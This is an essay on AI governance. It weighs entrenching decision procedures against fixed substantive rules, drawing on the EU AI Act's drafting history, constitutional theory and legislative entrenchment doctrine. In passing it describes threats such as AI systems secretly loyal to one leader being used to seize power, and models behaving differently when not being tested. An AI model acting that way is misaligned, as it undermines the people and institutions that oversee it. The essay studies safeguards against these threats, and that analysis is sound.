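# Locking In Revisable Procedures Instead of Fixed Rules for AI Governance

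## The worry about frozen rules and the proposal to lock in procedures

Locking in procedures is a proposal for governing very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters would make it hard to change how officials reach decisions about AI: who decides, by what vote, how often and on what information. They would leave the content of those decisions, such as a cap on the computing power used to build a model, open to change. Drafters of constitutions face the same underlying problem, because they must weigh a text that keeps its original meaning against one that changes with society. *Living constitutions* (2026) finds this tension in the written principles that developers train some AI models to follow. The problem is urgent for AI because of two conflicting worries, often held by the same people.

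One worry is that AI could let someone seize or hold power without other people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who run the ministries and workers who pay taxes, and all of them can refuse. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, the opening post of a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, argues that autonomous weapons and automated bureaucracies may end this dependence. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a head of state or the chief of an AI company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person, and then no longer need other people's help to seize power. This could happen without any malfunction, as long as the AI obeys. Existing checks may also fail just when people need them, because, as 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power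 concentration* points out, they date from a world that ran on human labour and had much more even capabilities. Once there is a capability gap, where actors with advanced AI far outmatch the bodies that should oversee them, those bodies can hardly impose new checks. Davidson and colleagues therefore want safeguards in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very fast progress would leave no time for slow trial and error. This is why some people want to write the checks now and make them hard to undo.

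However, legislators who act early do so when they know least, and critics fear that rules entrenched then will lock in the drafters' mistakes. This is the frozen-rules objection. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, Schrepel (2025) argues that a fixed rule for a changing technology becomes irrelevant, because the technology bypasses it, or harmful, because it preserves an outdated assumption. It can also be both, since a useless rule still gives false comfort. Advanced AI might let people freeze rules more completely than ever before. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, William MacAskill notes that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to implement commitments that bind indefinitely. He accepts the case for strong rules against AI-enabled coups. But he thinks nobody now has the wisdom to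 know the right answer to some questions, such as what rights AI systems should have and perhaps how to govern a national or multilateral AGI project. He would have major new laws lapse unless legislators renew them.

### How the EU's AI Act changed before it became law

The European Union's AI Act is a concrete example of the critics' worry. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a draft on 21 April 2021 that sorted AI systems into risk classes by what people would use them for. Software for screening job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) explains that a system's "intended purpose" influenced whether it counted as high-risk. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose. It can suggest a diagnosis in a hospital, write a limerick and produce computer code, so it belongs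 in several risk classes or in none.

Within months, several groups told the Commission that the draft had no answer to general-purpose AI. One was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, which took part in the Commission's August 2021 consultation and published the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on the 4th of that month. In late 2021, Slovenia held the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. In the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, the Slovenian presidency declared that general-purpose systems have no intended purpose, and that selling or using one should trigger none of the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) adds an exception for use in combination with high-risk applications. France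 then took over the presidency and, on 13 May 2022, proposed deleting the exemption and putting some duties on general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 6 December the Council of the EU (2022) adopted its negotiating position, which gave providers of general-purpose systems certain obligations. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 with a tiered regime for foundation models, the large models on which other firms build applications, and negotiators settled the final version that December. Every provider of a general-purpose model must now produce technical documentation, information for developers who build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, though the duties are lighter for most open-source models.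 Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against intrusion. Late in 2023 the presidency of the Council of the EU told national delegations that the new rules would require more centralised oversight, through a new AI Office. Legislators adopted the Act in June 2024.

Schrepel takes the late insertion of these rules as proof that nobody can predict a technology like AI well enough to write lasting rules for it. In his view, broader wording would not have saved the draft, because the fault lay in its organising idea, which courts cannot correct through interpretation. He argues that the draft was saved by timing, because if the EU had adopted the Act before November 2022, its structure would have been locked in before foundation models became commercially significant.

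Uuk (2026) draws the opposite lesson in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. He argues that ChatGPT made a known problem politically impossible to ignore, and that the EU's institutions reworked the law as the technology changed, which critics say they cannot do. Uuk has a stake in this argument because he heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the provisions he defends. He also credits Slovenia with the first hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, but doesn't mention that this treatment was an exemption.

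Still, the documents support him on who knew what and when. Critics had described the gap fifteen months before ChatGPT, and France had moved to close it six months before. Schrepel's claim about timing is harder to test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but every change in this sequence was made to a draft that bound no one. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) reports that an amending regulation has since postponed the adopted Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, though moving a date is much easier than replacing an organising idea. The Act is also ordinary EU legislation. If legislators had made the 2021 scheme harder to amend than other laws, rebuilding it after adoption would have been harder still, so the objection to entrenched checks is stronger than the AI Act alone would suggest.

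### The basic terms

Suppose a country bans training an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power unless a five-member licensing board approves. That limit is a *substantive rule*, which governs what people may or must do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) classifies criteria for certifying AI models as substantive under US administrative law, because they concern rights and obligations. A *procedural rule* sets who decides, by what vote, when and on what information. In this example, it might let the board change the limit only by four votes out of five, and only after publishing the safety tests it relied on.

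*Entrenchment* makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary rule of the same kind. The country could entrench the board's voting rule by requiring a two-thirds vote of parliament to change it, whereas a bare majority can change most statutes.

A rule can be hard to amend and still have no effect. *Binding force* is a rule's power to constrain an actor who would prefer to be free of it. The compute limit has binding force if the head of an AI company wants to train a much larger model but cannot, for example because no data centre will run the job without a licence. If she can go ahead anyway, the limit has no binding force, however many votes parliament would need to repeal it. Ball opens with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" are enough against people who seek power, which is a question about binding force.

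Two kinds of change remain. *Error correction* changes a rule so that it serves its purpose better in light of new information. The board corrects an error if it lowers the limit because new training methods have made small models as dangerous as large ones used to be, or if it raises the limit because tests show that models just above it are harmless. *Erosion* is a formally lawful change that frees an actor from a constraint the rule's makers meant to impose. This would happen if the government filled the board with friends of the company's head, and they published some tests and voted four to one to exempt her data centres. On paper, that decision would look the same as an error correction.

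### The argument for locking in procedures

With these terms the proposal can take the form of an argument:

1. Some constraint on the people who command very powerful AI must bind before the capability gap opens.
2. Nobody yet knows the right substantive rules.
3. People can choose good procedures with less knowledge than they would need to choose good substantive rules.
4. Lawmakers can hold procedures fixed while the substance changes through them.
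5. Changes made through those procedures will correct errors more often than they strip away protections.

Therefore lawmakers should entrench procedures before the gap opens and leave the substantive rules open to revision.

Schrepel makes a similar proposal in the literature on regulation. He wants a modular law in which liability frameworks and fundamental rights stay fixed while technical thresholds, such as compute limits, change quickly. The argument above is more radical because it would fix only procedures, whereas his stable layer still contains a good deal of substantive law.

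We grant premise 1 for the sake of argument, though many people would not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why the available means of correction would fail. 80,000 Hours concedes that power might stay distributed by default, for instance if automated AI research gives no developer a lasting lead. People who reject the premise have little reason to entrench anything early, and so little need for a way around the frozen-rules objection. The dispute over procedures is therefore mainly among people who accept the premise.

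Premise 2, about ignorance, is easy to overstate. Davidson and colleagues propose that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and it is hard to think of a discovery that would make this a mistake. The ignorance is about details, such as how many systems are enough and which tests would reveal that a model is secretly loyal to someone. If lawmakers already know a fair number of sound substantive rules, they have a reason to entrench some of them alongside the procedures.

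The classic support for premise 3, on choosing procedures with less knowledge, comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. They argued in 1962 that people who disagree about particular outcomes may still agree on the rules for later decisions, because none of them knows what position they will be in by then. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda on rules for AI agents that operate in buildings, takes up this argument. Davidson and colleagues similarly reason that, behind a veil of ignorance, even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against a coup. These arguments show that people could agree on procedures early, but not that the procedures would be good, since a group can be unanimous about a bad voting rule. The support also weakens as one company or government pulls ahead,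 because its leaders find out which side of the rule they will be on and lose their reason to agree.

The AI Act supplies some different, though limited, evidence for premise 3. Nobody designed the EU's legislative procedure with AI in mind, but it coped with a change in the technology that the Commission's classification, written specifically for AI, could not handle. However, the procedure never faced a participant that had far stronger AI than everyone else and wanted to get rid of the rules.

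The separation in premise 4 between fixed procedures and changing substance looks less clean in the case of the licensing board. A rule that demands four votes out of five favours whatever limit the board starts with. Two members can keep that limit in place for years after the evidence no longer supports it, which leaves the country with a frozen substantive rule that it never entrenched. The extent of this problem depends on the procedure. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* treats it as a design question about which rules belong at which level and how hard each level should be to amend.

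Premise 5 is a forecast about who will use the procedures and for what. Slovenia's exemption and France's reversal came out of the same Council negotiation within six months of each other, so an open procedure can be used to correct its own mistakes, at least where no participant is strong enough to prevent it. The people in premise 1 might be strong enough. Davidson and colleagues admit a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, and 80,000 Hours admits much the same. Davidson and colleagues reply that no leader can unilaterally remove certain safeguards, such as technically enforced terms of service, and that some leaders will never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity. The first part of that reply does little to address the risk to safeguards that a majority friendly to the leader can vote away.

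## Whether procedure can be separated from substance

Premise 3, that choosing good procedures takes less knowledge than choosing good substantive rules, assumes that drafters can separate the two. A compute limit and a voting rule are easy to tell apart, but some rules that look procedural, such as one giving one country more votes than another, still hand power to particular people. Constitutional theorists have argued about this boundary for decades, mostly in debates over whether one generation may bind the next and whether judges may strike down laws that a majority passed. Their arguments matter for AI because anyone who locks in a procedure before the capability gap opens will also bind people who had no vote on it.

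### Why a group needs settled procedures

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Holmes (1988) asked how a government can rest on the consent of the governed when a convention two centuries ago pre-empted the consent of everyone born since. For this reason, Thomas Jefferson wanted laws to expire so that each generation could make its own. Holmes's answer, as Kis (2009) reconstructs it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that people cannot decide anything together until they share a way of deciding. If the losers can reopen the voting rule after every vote, no vote settles anything. Founders who make the rule hard to change therefore give their successors an ability to decide together that they would otherwise lack. Holmes (2012) makes a similar point in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, where he argues that a people cannot adopt majority rule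 by majority vote unless they already accept that majorities decide.

This is a good argument for having a settled procedure, but a weaker one for entrenching it. The British Parliament can rewrite election law by the same bare majority it uses for other statutes, and it still passes laws. Entrenchment also protects the procedure from someone who wants to rewrite it in order to win, and that protection needs its own justification.

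Many writers have turned to precommitment, where a person deliberately restricts what they can do later. The social scientist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows their song would lure him to his death, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore his later pleas. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared a state's fundamental laws to a king's standing order that his ministers disobey him if he commands something unlawful.

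Elster later came to doubt that the comparison works for whole societies. *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2006) gives two reasons. A constitution binds much less tightly than a savings scheme that blocks withdrawals until Christmas, for example. It is also unclear which "self" is being bound. A convention that writes a constitution and then disbands has no later self to bind, though a legislature that writes the rules for future legislatures comes a little closer to binding itself. Holmes adds that Ulysses was already the captain of an obedient crew when he gave his order, whereas a people without decision rules cannot give orders at all.

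Holmes thinks that small, powerful groups can bind themselves and often gain by doing so. For example, a government that commits to repaying its debts can borrow more cheaply than one that doesn't. This argument fits the founders of an AI project better than it fits a nation, since a few governments or companies already have leaders and ways of making decisions. But a government has this incentive only while it needs lenders, and the leaders of an AI project might need very little from anyone once they are far ahead.

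The Ulysses story also differs from the AI case in who has the better judgement. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. In the myth, the answer is easy because the earlier Ulysses is sober and the later one is enchanted. With AI, future lawmakers will know far more about the technology than today's, but whoever controls it may also control them. It would make sense to trust today's lawmakers about how to resist pressure and their successors about the facts. That is a reason to bind successors on matters such as who may dismiss a reviewer, but let them decide matters such as how much computing power is dangerous.

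### Disagreement about the procedure itself

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is the best-known critic of constitutional precommitment. According to Kis, Waldron thinks Holmes's argument fails because choosing a procedure isn't really precommitment. Ulysses rules out a particular act, swimming to the island, whereas a group that adopts majority voting rules out no particular decision, since anything the majority chooses will be valid. Waldron calls this kind of choice "procedural pre-decision". If he is right, locking in a pure procedure is much less objectionable than locking in a compute limit, which would strengthen the case for the proposal.

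Waldron's main objection to precommitment is a more serious problem for locking in procedures. Ulysses is one man who is sane at one time and enchanted at another, whereas members of a political community disagree in good faith the whole time. When a later majority rejects what the founders wrote, opinion has shifted without anyone losing their reason, and nothing makes the founders' opinion the community's real one. Waldron aims this objection at entrenched principles and the judges who enforce them, but people disagree about procedures too. A later majority that prefers a different voting rule could say that the founders' rule is just the preference of an earlier majority.

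Waldron's critics turned this point against him, asking why, if people disagree about procedures as much as about outcomes, they shouldn't skip the procedures and take a stand on the outcomes. The philosopher Thomas Christiano described a regress in which each dispute needs a higher procedure to settle it, and people will dispute that procedure too. Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, replies that people who disagree still have to act together, so they must choose some procedure and weigh the reasons for it, such as fairness and giving everyone a voice, even if they disagree about those reasons. He also points out that "the legislature decides, except when it violates rights" cannot serve as the rule, because people disagree about whether a law violates rights.

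The reply justifies choosing a procedure today, but not stopping people from choosing another one tomorrow. The complaint about rule by an earlier majority therefore applies to entrenched procedures too, though in a milder form. A later majority can still get most of what it wants on substance under an entrenched voting rule, but not under an entrenched compute limit.

Kis reports the further objection that Ulysses stays in charge because his crew carry out an exact instruction, whereas judges have to interpret vague principles and so end up ruling in their own right. The five-member licensing board imagined earlier would also have to use its own judgement. Its founders want it to weigh evidence they have never seen, and it could not correct their errors if it only carried out their instructions. So the founders have to give up the control that Ulysses kept and trust people whose decisions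 they cannot foresee.

### Judging a procedure without knowing the right answers

To choose a good procedure, drafters need a way to compare procedures. If the only test were whether a procedure produced the right decisions, they would have to know the right decisions already, and premise 3 would fail. Waldron accepts that there are other tests, and quotes the legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh, who argues that people can compare institutions on general grounds without knowing exactly which rights anyone has. Kis calls such grounds "content-independent evidence".

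Kis's own example compares votes by the whole public with votes by elected representatives. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet seems to favour the public. If each voter is independently more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With voters who are each right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Kis objects that voters in a very large group have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote among millions almost never changes the result. Their accuracy may then fall below one half, in which case adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Representatives have staff, time and a real chance of casting the deciding vote, so studying the question is worthwhile for them.

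This supports premise 3, because the comparison depends on what gives people a reason to learn, and drafters can judge that without knowing which laws are right. In AI governance, a full-time licensing board likewise has more reason than a voter to read a model's safety tests, whatever the tests show. However, Kis deliberately assumes that citizens and officials are public-spirited. Premise 1 is about people who may not be, and an official's knowledge doesn't help if the official works for the wrong person.

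Even when officials are honest, choosing a voting rule requires judging which mistakes are worse. Suppose that each of the five board members judges a proposed change correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. Under a bare majority, the board would adopt a good change about 68% of the time and a bad change about 32% of the time. If four votes are needed, the figures fall to about 34% and 9%. The stricter rule blocks most of the bad changes that would have passed under a bare majority, but also about half of the good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the stricter rule is better only when the average harm from a bad change is more than 1.5 times the average benefit of a good one.

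So the drafters need to know roughly how competent the members are, how often people will propose bad changes, and how bad those changes would be. The last two are partly questions about AI. Someone who thinks a single reckless training run could be catastrophic will want four votes, while someone who mainly fears losing useful medicines to an outdated limit will want three. The drafters still don't need to know what the limit should be, and rough answers to these questions may be enough.

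The long argument about judicial review is less encouraging. Courts have struck down statutes for some two centuries, yet Waldron's verdict, quoted in *In Defense of Judicial Review*, is that reasons based on outcomes are "at best inconclusive". Rosalind Dixon finds an outcome-based case for a weak form of review, but says that people must ultimately assess it against each country's history and practice. If experts still disagree about whether such a familiar institution improves decisions, people designing a new one for AI should not expect to know which of two plausible designs is better, though they may still be able to recognise a hopeless one.

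### Ely and Tribe on whether a process can be neutral

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely made the most influential attempt to give courts a purely procedural job. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he argued that judges should keep the political process open, for example by protecting free speech and the right to vote, and stop majorities from shutting minorities out of it through prejudice. Because judges are unelected, he thought they should not impose their own view of which values matter most. He compared the judge to a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage, not because the wrong team has scored.

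Ely also argued against entrenching substantive rules, and his argument closely resembles the frozen-rules objection. In 1919 the United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its Constitution because temperance seemed to be a fundamental value. By 1933 it no longer did, and the country repealed the ban. Ely thought this tends to happen when people use a constitution to freeze a policy. The amendment process let Americans undo their mistake.

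Laurence Tribe, another American constitutional scholar, replied in the same year in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*. He pointed out that the Constitution is full of openly substantive commitments, such as religious freedom and the abolition of slavery. More importantly, he argued that nobody can specify a fair process without deciding what people are owed. Specifying one requires saying who gets a vote and why participation matters. The usual answer is that people deserve respect, but that is a substantive value with consequences well beyond voting. Protecting minorities raises the same difficulty. Pickpockets are a minority, and the majority passes laws against them. To explain why courts should protect Catholics and not pickpockets, a judge needs a view about which activities deserve protection.

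Tribe is right about this, and the point also applies to Waldron's majority rule. Eisgruber (2002), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, quotes Waldron's defence of majority decision as a way of respecting persons, because it gives each person's view equal weight. Anyone who rejects that value has no reason to accept the procedure. Supporters of locking in procedures therefore can't claim to be neutral, and they can't answer someone the procedure leaves out by saying "let the procedure decide".

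But a rule can rest on values without settling every question people might later dispute. Free speech rests on a view of what people are owed, and it also lets them argue for and against a compute limit. Putting a compute limit in the constitution would settle that question until opponents could amend it. So Tribe's reply defeats Ely's claim that the distinction between keeping a process open and freezing a policy is free of values, but the distinction still holds as a difference of degree.

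Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, similarly argues that purely procedural justifications for entrenchment fail. In his view, even a broad consensus among the founders doesn't entitle them to entrench whatever they like, because ordinary majorities have democratic standing too. Entrenchment needs a substantive reason, which is that it helps make the majority's laws acceptable to everyone. By that standard, he finds it less problematic to entrench guarantees of the democratic process and rights that ensure respect for individuals than to entrench cultural traditions or economic policy.

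### Fixed votes in a multilateral AGI project

A proposal by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar shows how hard it can be to separate procedure from substance. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), they consider what would happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it was in effect a world government. They think that taking this possibility seriously strengthens the case for a project run by a coalition of democratic countries, each with a fixed share of the votes. They present the note as work in progress and hold its conclusions weakly.

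Their reasons are practical. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly with digital citizens, or with children grown in artificial wombs and raised by robots. If the project gave every person one vote, the country that grew fastest could take control. If it gave every country one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Weighting the votes avoids this imbalance and makes the arrangement easier for the United States to accept, and fixing the weights means a country can't gain votes by growing.

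Suppose a project has two members, A with 60 million people and B with 40 million, and gives them 60 and 40 votes. If B then grows to 400 million people, most of them digital, one vote per person would give it about 87% of the votes. It still has 40% under the fixed weights, and each of its inhabitants counts for a tenth as much as an inhabitant of A. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the weights could eventually become "very disproportionate".

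A rule for counting votes is procedural by any ordinary definition, but it is also a decision about who governs. The outcome can depend on whether votes are weighted by population or by economic output. MacAskill and Hadshar list eight countries as most likely to take part: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The United States has somewhat less than half of the group's population and well over half of its economic output. Under a simple majority rule, it would need allies if votes were weighted by population but could decide alone if they were weighted by output. The weights would also affect who could meet any other majority or consent requirements the project set.

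The fixed weights also bear on what rights digital beings should have, a moral question that MacAskill thinks nobody can yet answer. The rule denies B's 360 million new inhabitants an equal say if they are people in the morally relevant sense, but it prevents a fraud if they are software that B has copied to win votes. The drafters would have to choose a rule before knowing which is true. They could let each country decide whether its digital citizens vote at home, but then the same problem would arise within countries. A reader who commented on MacAskill and Hadshar's note on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the fastest-growing faction inside a democracy could take over that democracy, and with it the country's fixed share of the project.

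Premise 3 is weak here because drafters could choose good weights only by forecasting population growth after AGI and knowing which beings count. That seems to take no less knowledge than choosing a compute limit, and it may take more. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that it takes less. They want the whole arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. In a footnote to the passage about disproportionate weights, they give the difficulty of designing a world government as another reason for this. They would therefore leave this procedure open to revision, much as supporters of premise 2 would leave the substance open.

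### Which guarantees error correction needs

The boundary is one of degree, so any rule proposed for entrenchment can be judged by how much its drafters would have to know about future AI to write it well, and by how far it decides in advance who wins. A compute limit requires a lot of knowledge and settles its question outright. Assigning fixed votes to named countries requires at least as much knowledge and divides power among them. A requirement of four votes out of five requires less, though it favours whatever limit is already in place. Some rules that Tribe would rightly call substantive require even less knowledge and decide less in advance, because they protect what a procedure needs to correct errors.

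One of these is access to information. The licensing board can't correct a limit that is too high unless its members can see the tests showing that smaller models have become dangerous. If the company decides what they see, they have only the company's own account to vote on. The board therefore needs a legal right to the company's information, which the company will often have commercial reasons to resist.

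The board also depends on people who are free to object. An engineer may notice that a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it, but if she could lose her career by speaking up, the board may never know to ask about it. Protecting her means limiting what her employer may do to her, which is a substantive rule about employment. Board members need the same freedom, because a dissent they cannot publish gives nobody outside a reason to reexamine the board's decision.

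Finally, the reviewers need secure tenure, meaning that the people whose conduct they review cannot remove them for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Otherwise the government could replace two members who oppose it and win the vote four to one without breaking the voting rule. Tenure can also do harm, because it protects bad reviewers as well as good ones. If the head of an AI company has already filled the board with her friends, secure tenure keeps them there. The protection is therefore only as good as the method of appointment, which is itself a procedure that distributes power.

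Drafters can see the need for these guarantees without knowing much about AI. They only need to know that officials make mistakes, people often hide evidence against themselves, and people who fear dismissal tend to keep quiet. These facts predate computers, and new training methods are unlikely to change them. A discovery next year could easily make today's compute limit absurd, but it is much harder to imagine one that would justify keeping evidence from reviewers.

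Drafters who entrench procedural details now risk freezing a mistake, just as they would with a compute limit, because the details take nearly as much technical knowledge to get right. Some test results would help an attacker, so requiring everything to be public could be a serious mistake, and somebody has to decide what to withhold. Nobody knows which records will matter most for judging a model in ten years. AI systems may do much of the reviewing. A guarantee written for human office-holders would then protect the wrong thing, and the rule would instead have to stop the people under review from altering the system that reviews them.

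Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for a short list of guarantees in general terms, less plausible for the exact voting rule, and least plausible for the division of votes among the parties, which they would probably fight over hardest. But someone has to interpret general terms. For example, a company can hand over ten thousand pages and claim that it has provided access to information, so the board will need someone with the authority to rule that it has not.

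## Which legal instruments can hold a procedure in place

A legal right to see a company's safety tests protects the licensing board only until someone repeals it. The same is true of the board members' tenure and of the rule that changing the compute limit takes four votes out of five. How long each of these lasts depends on the document that contains it. If the four-vote rule is in the board's own rulebook, and three members can amend the rulebook, those three can delete the rule and then raise the limit. If parliament puts the rule in a statute, the board can't change it, but a bare majority of parliament can. If the rule were in a constitution that takes two-thirds of parliament to amend, a bare majority couldn't change it either.

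The usual arrangements, with American law as the example for all but treaties, are these:

| Instrument | Who can change it, and by what vote | How someone bound by it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress usually propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states ratify it | A state cannot lawfully leave without the others' consent |
| Ordinary statute | A majority of both houses with the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it | A company can move its work abroad, if the law does not follow it there |
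| Treaty | The parties, by whatever vote the treaty sets | A party gives notice, if the treaty allows withdrawal |
| Company charter (Delaware) | The board proposes a change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the charter demands more | Shareholders can sell, and the company can merge or reincorporate elsewhere |
| Published company policy | The company alone, usually through its managers or board | The company withdraws the policy |

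A legal document's name is a poor guide to how hard it is to change. The political scientist Donald Lutz ranked 32 national constitutions by how difficult they are to amend. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* calls his study the leading one, though outdated. The US Constitution ranked as the hardest to amend and New Zealand's as the easiest, because a simple majority of New Zealand's single-chamber parliament can amend it. On that ranking, a review board established in New Zealand's constitution would be little safer than one established in any other New Zealand law.

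### Whether a legislature can bind its successors

Amending the American Constitution is slow, so legislators might try to write the same protection into a statute. Suppose Congress creates the licensing board by an ordinary vote and requires a two-thirds majority to abolish it. Most American constitutional lawyers think the two-thirds clause would be worthless. According to Levinson and Sachs (2015) in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the consensus is that a later majority could ignore the clause and repeal the law by an ordinary vote, and courts would presumably side with that majority if they agreed to hear the case.

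The doctrine comes from Britain, where the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that every parliament has the same absolute authority as the one before. The US Supreme Court applied the idea in 1879. An Ohio statute had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, and a later legislature wanted to move the seat. The Court allowed the move, reasoning that each legislature must be free to respond to "the varying circumstances and present exigencies" of its own time. The frozen-rules objection rests on the same reasoning. *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a post on the legal blog Point of Order, explains that critics of the US Senate's voting rules rely on the same line of cases.

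Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and scholars should abandon the doctrine that a legislature cannot bind its successors. They imagine a statute that bans bicycles in the park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. A later simple majority could repeal the two-thirds clause first and then the ban, but Posner and Vermeule answer that the drafters can make the clause apply to itself. This technique raises its own problems about amendment rules.

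Posner and Vermeule also think entrenchment can be useful. An ordinary statute lasts until someone repeals it, which is only one possible balance between stability and flexibility. Congress already chooses more flexibility when it gives a law an expiry date, and they see no reason why it shouldn't be able to choose more stability. Without that option, legislators may use clumsier methods. For example, a Congress that wants to convince foreign adversaries of its resolve could protect a large military budget by requiring a two-thirds vote to change it, or it could station troops abroad and expect later governments to find it hard to bring them home. Future majorities might well prefer the budget rule.

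Posner and Vermeule point out that the Constitution grants legislative powers to Congress without dividing them between one Congress and the next. They find the appeal to equal authority empty, because if every legislature may bind its successors, all have the same formal power. Earlier legislatures have more influence in any case, since fewer existing laws limit them. They consider the appeal to tradition even weaker, because it would bind today's Congress to the practice of past legislatures in order to show that past legislatures cannot bind it. They also dispute the tradition itself. Parliament entrenched the unions with Scotland and Ireland by statutes of 1706 and 1800, and although later parliaments disregarded parts of those statutes, the arrangements outlasted many constitutions.

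Posner and Vermeule's argument is less helpful to someone designing a licensing board than it first seems. They hold that a later majority would act illegally if it ignored an entrenched statute, but they take no position on whether courts should stop it. They also concede that legislators could evade the bicycle ban without repealing it, for example by renaming the park a recreational area or ordering the police to ignore cyclists. They reply that interpreters routinely expose such tricks in tax and constitutional law, but someone must have the power to do so. A legislature could leave the board's voting rule alone and move the licensing of military models to a friendlier agency. Without a court or another body willing to object, the entrenched rule would have little force.

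In reply, Roberts and Chemerinsky defended the doctrine in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). Levinson and Sachs summarise critics of entrenchment as arguing that later legislatures will know more than earlier ones, and that entrenchment would increase the damage a badly motivated or freakish majority could do. In Roberts and Chemerinsky's example, a narrow majority bans the death penalty, expects angry voters to remove it from office at the next election, and entrenches the ban so that its successors cannot restore executions.

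The point about knowledge has little force against guarantees such as secure tenure. The point about bad majorities is more troubling for supporters of locking in procedures. If any majority can entrench, one friendly to the head of an AI company might entrench her exemption from the compute limit as firmly as an earlier majority entrenched the board.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport offer a different reply in a 1995 argument quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)*. They reason that a statute that binds later legislatures works exactly like a constitutional amendment, which the US Constitution allows only through the demanding procedure in Article V. They would accept a supermajority rule that an ordinary majority could change, such as a Senate rule requiring a special majority for tax increases.

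In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) propose a test for when entrenchment is desirable. They presume against entrenching a law unless passing it took the same supermajority that repealing it would take. Suppose 51 members of a 100-seat chamber pass a law and declare that repealing it takes 67 votes. Opponents could win 66 seats at a later election and still be unable to repeal it. If the law had needed 67 votes to pass, its supporters would have had to persuade 16 more members. Rappaport and McGinnis argue that this higher threshold improves the quality of the laws that pass, which compensates for the danger of making them hard to repeal.

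Their test would stop a narrow majority from entrenching an exemption for one company, and that alone makes it a better guide for AI than an unlimited power to entrench. But it doesn't guarantee good rules: Article V is symmetric, and the national ban on alcohol was still adopted under it. The test also slows action, because two-thirds of a legislature would have to agree before the capability gap opens, while a bare majority might act sooner.

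The doctrine has survived so far. Levinson and Sachs still described it as conventional wisdom thirteen years after Posner and Vermeule attacked it. In his book review *Superstatutes*, Vermeule himself refers to the "standard view" that Congress cannot demand a supermajority for repeal. Drafters of American AI laws would be unwise to count on the courts abandoning the doctrine.

### Review duties and renewal votes in ordinary statutes

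If an ordinary American statute requires the licensing board to review the compute limit every two years, the duty lasts only until a majority in Congress wants to end it. Congress could repeal the duty, postpone the next review, or exempt a particular project from its results. A renewal vote has the same weakness. Suppose a statute gives the president emergency control over large data centres for five years and lets the power lapse unless Congress renews it. In the fourth year, Congress can delete the expiry date with no more votes than a renewal would have needed. The renewal requirement keeps the power from continuing through inaction, but it doesn't stop a majority from making the power permanent.

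The Gramm-Rudman Act of 1985 set targets for reducing the US budget deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if Congress missed them. Levinson and Sachs note that nothing in law kept a later majority from revising or repealing the act. Its designers hoped that members would be afraid to abandon the targets in public, but Congress loosened them in 1987 and replaced them with a different system in 1990.

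An ordinary statute can still be firm enough, depending on whom it is meant to restrain. The chief executive of an AI company cannot repeal a statutory review duty herself. She would have to persuade legislators to do it, in public, and her rivals might lobby against her. A president whose party controls both houses could get it repealed much more easily. The same duty might therefore seriously constrain a company that wants to seize power but barely constrain a government that does.

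### Political and practical obstacles to repeal

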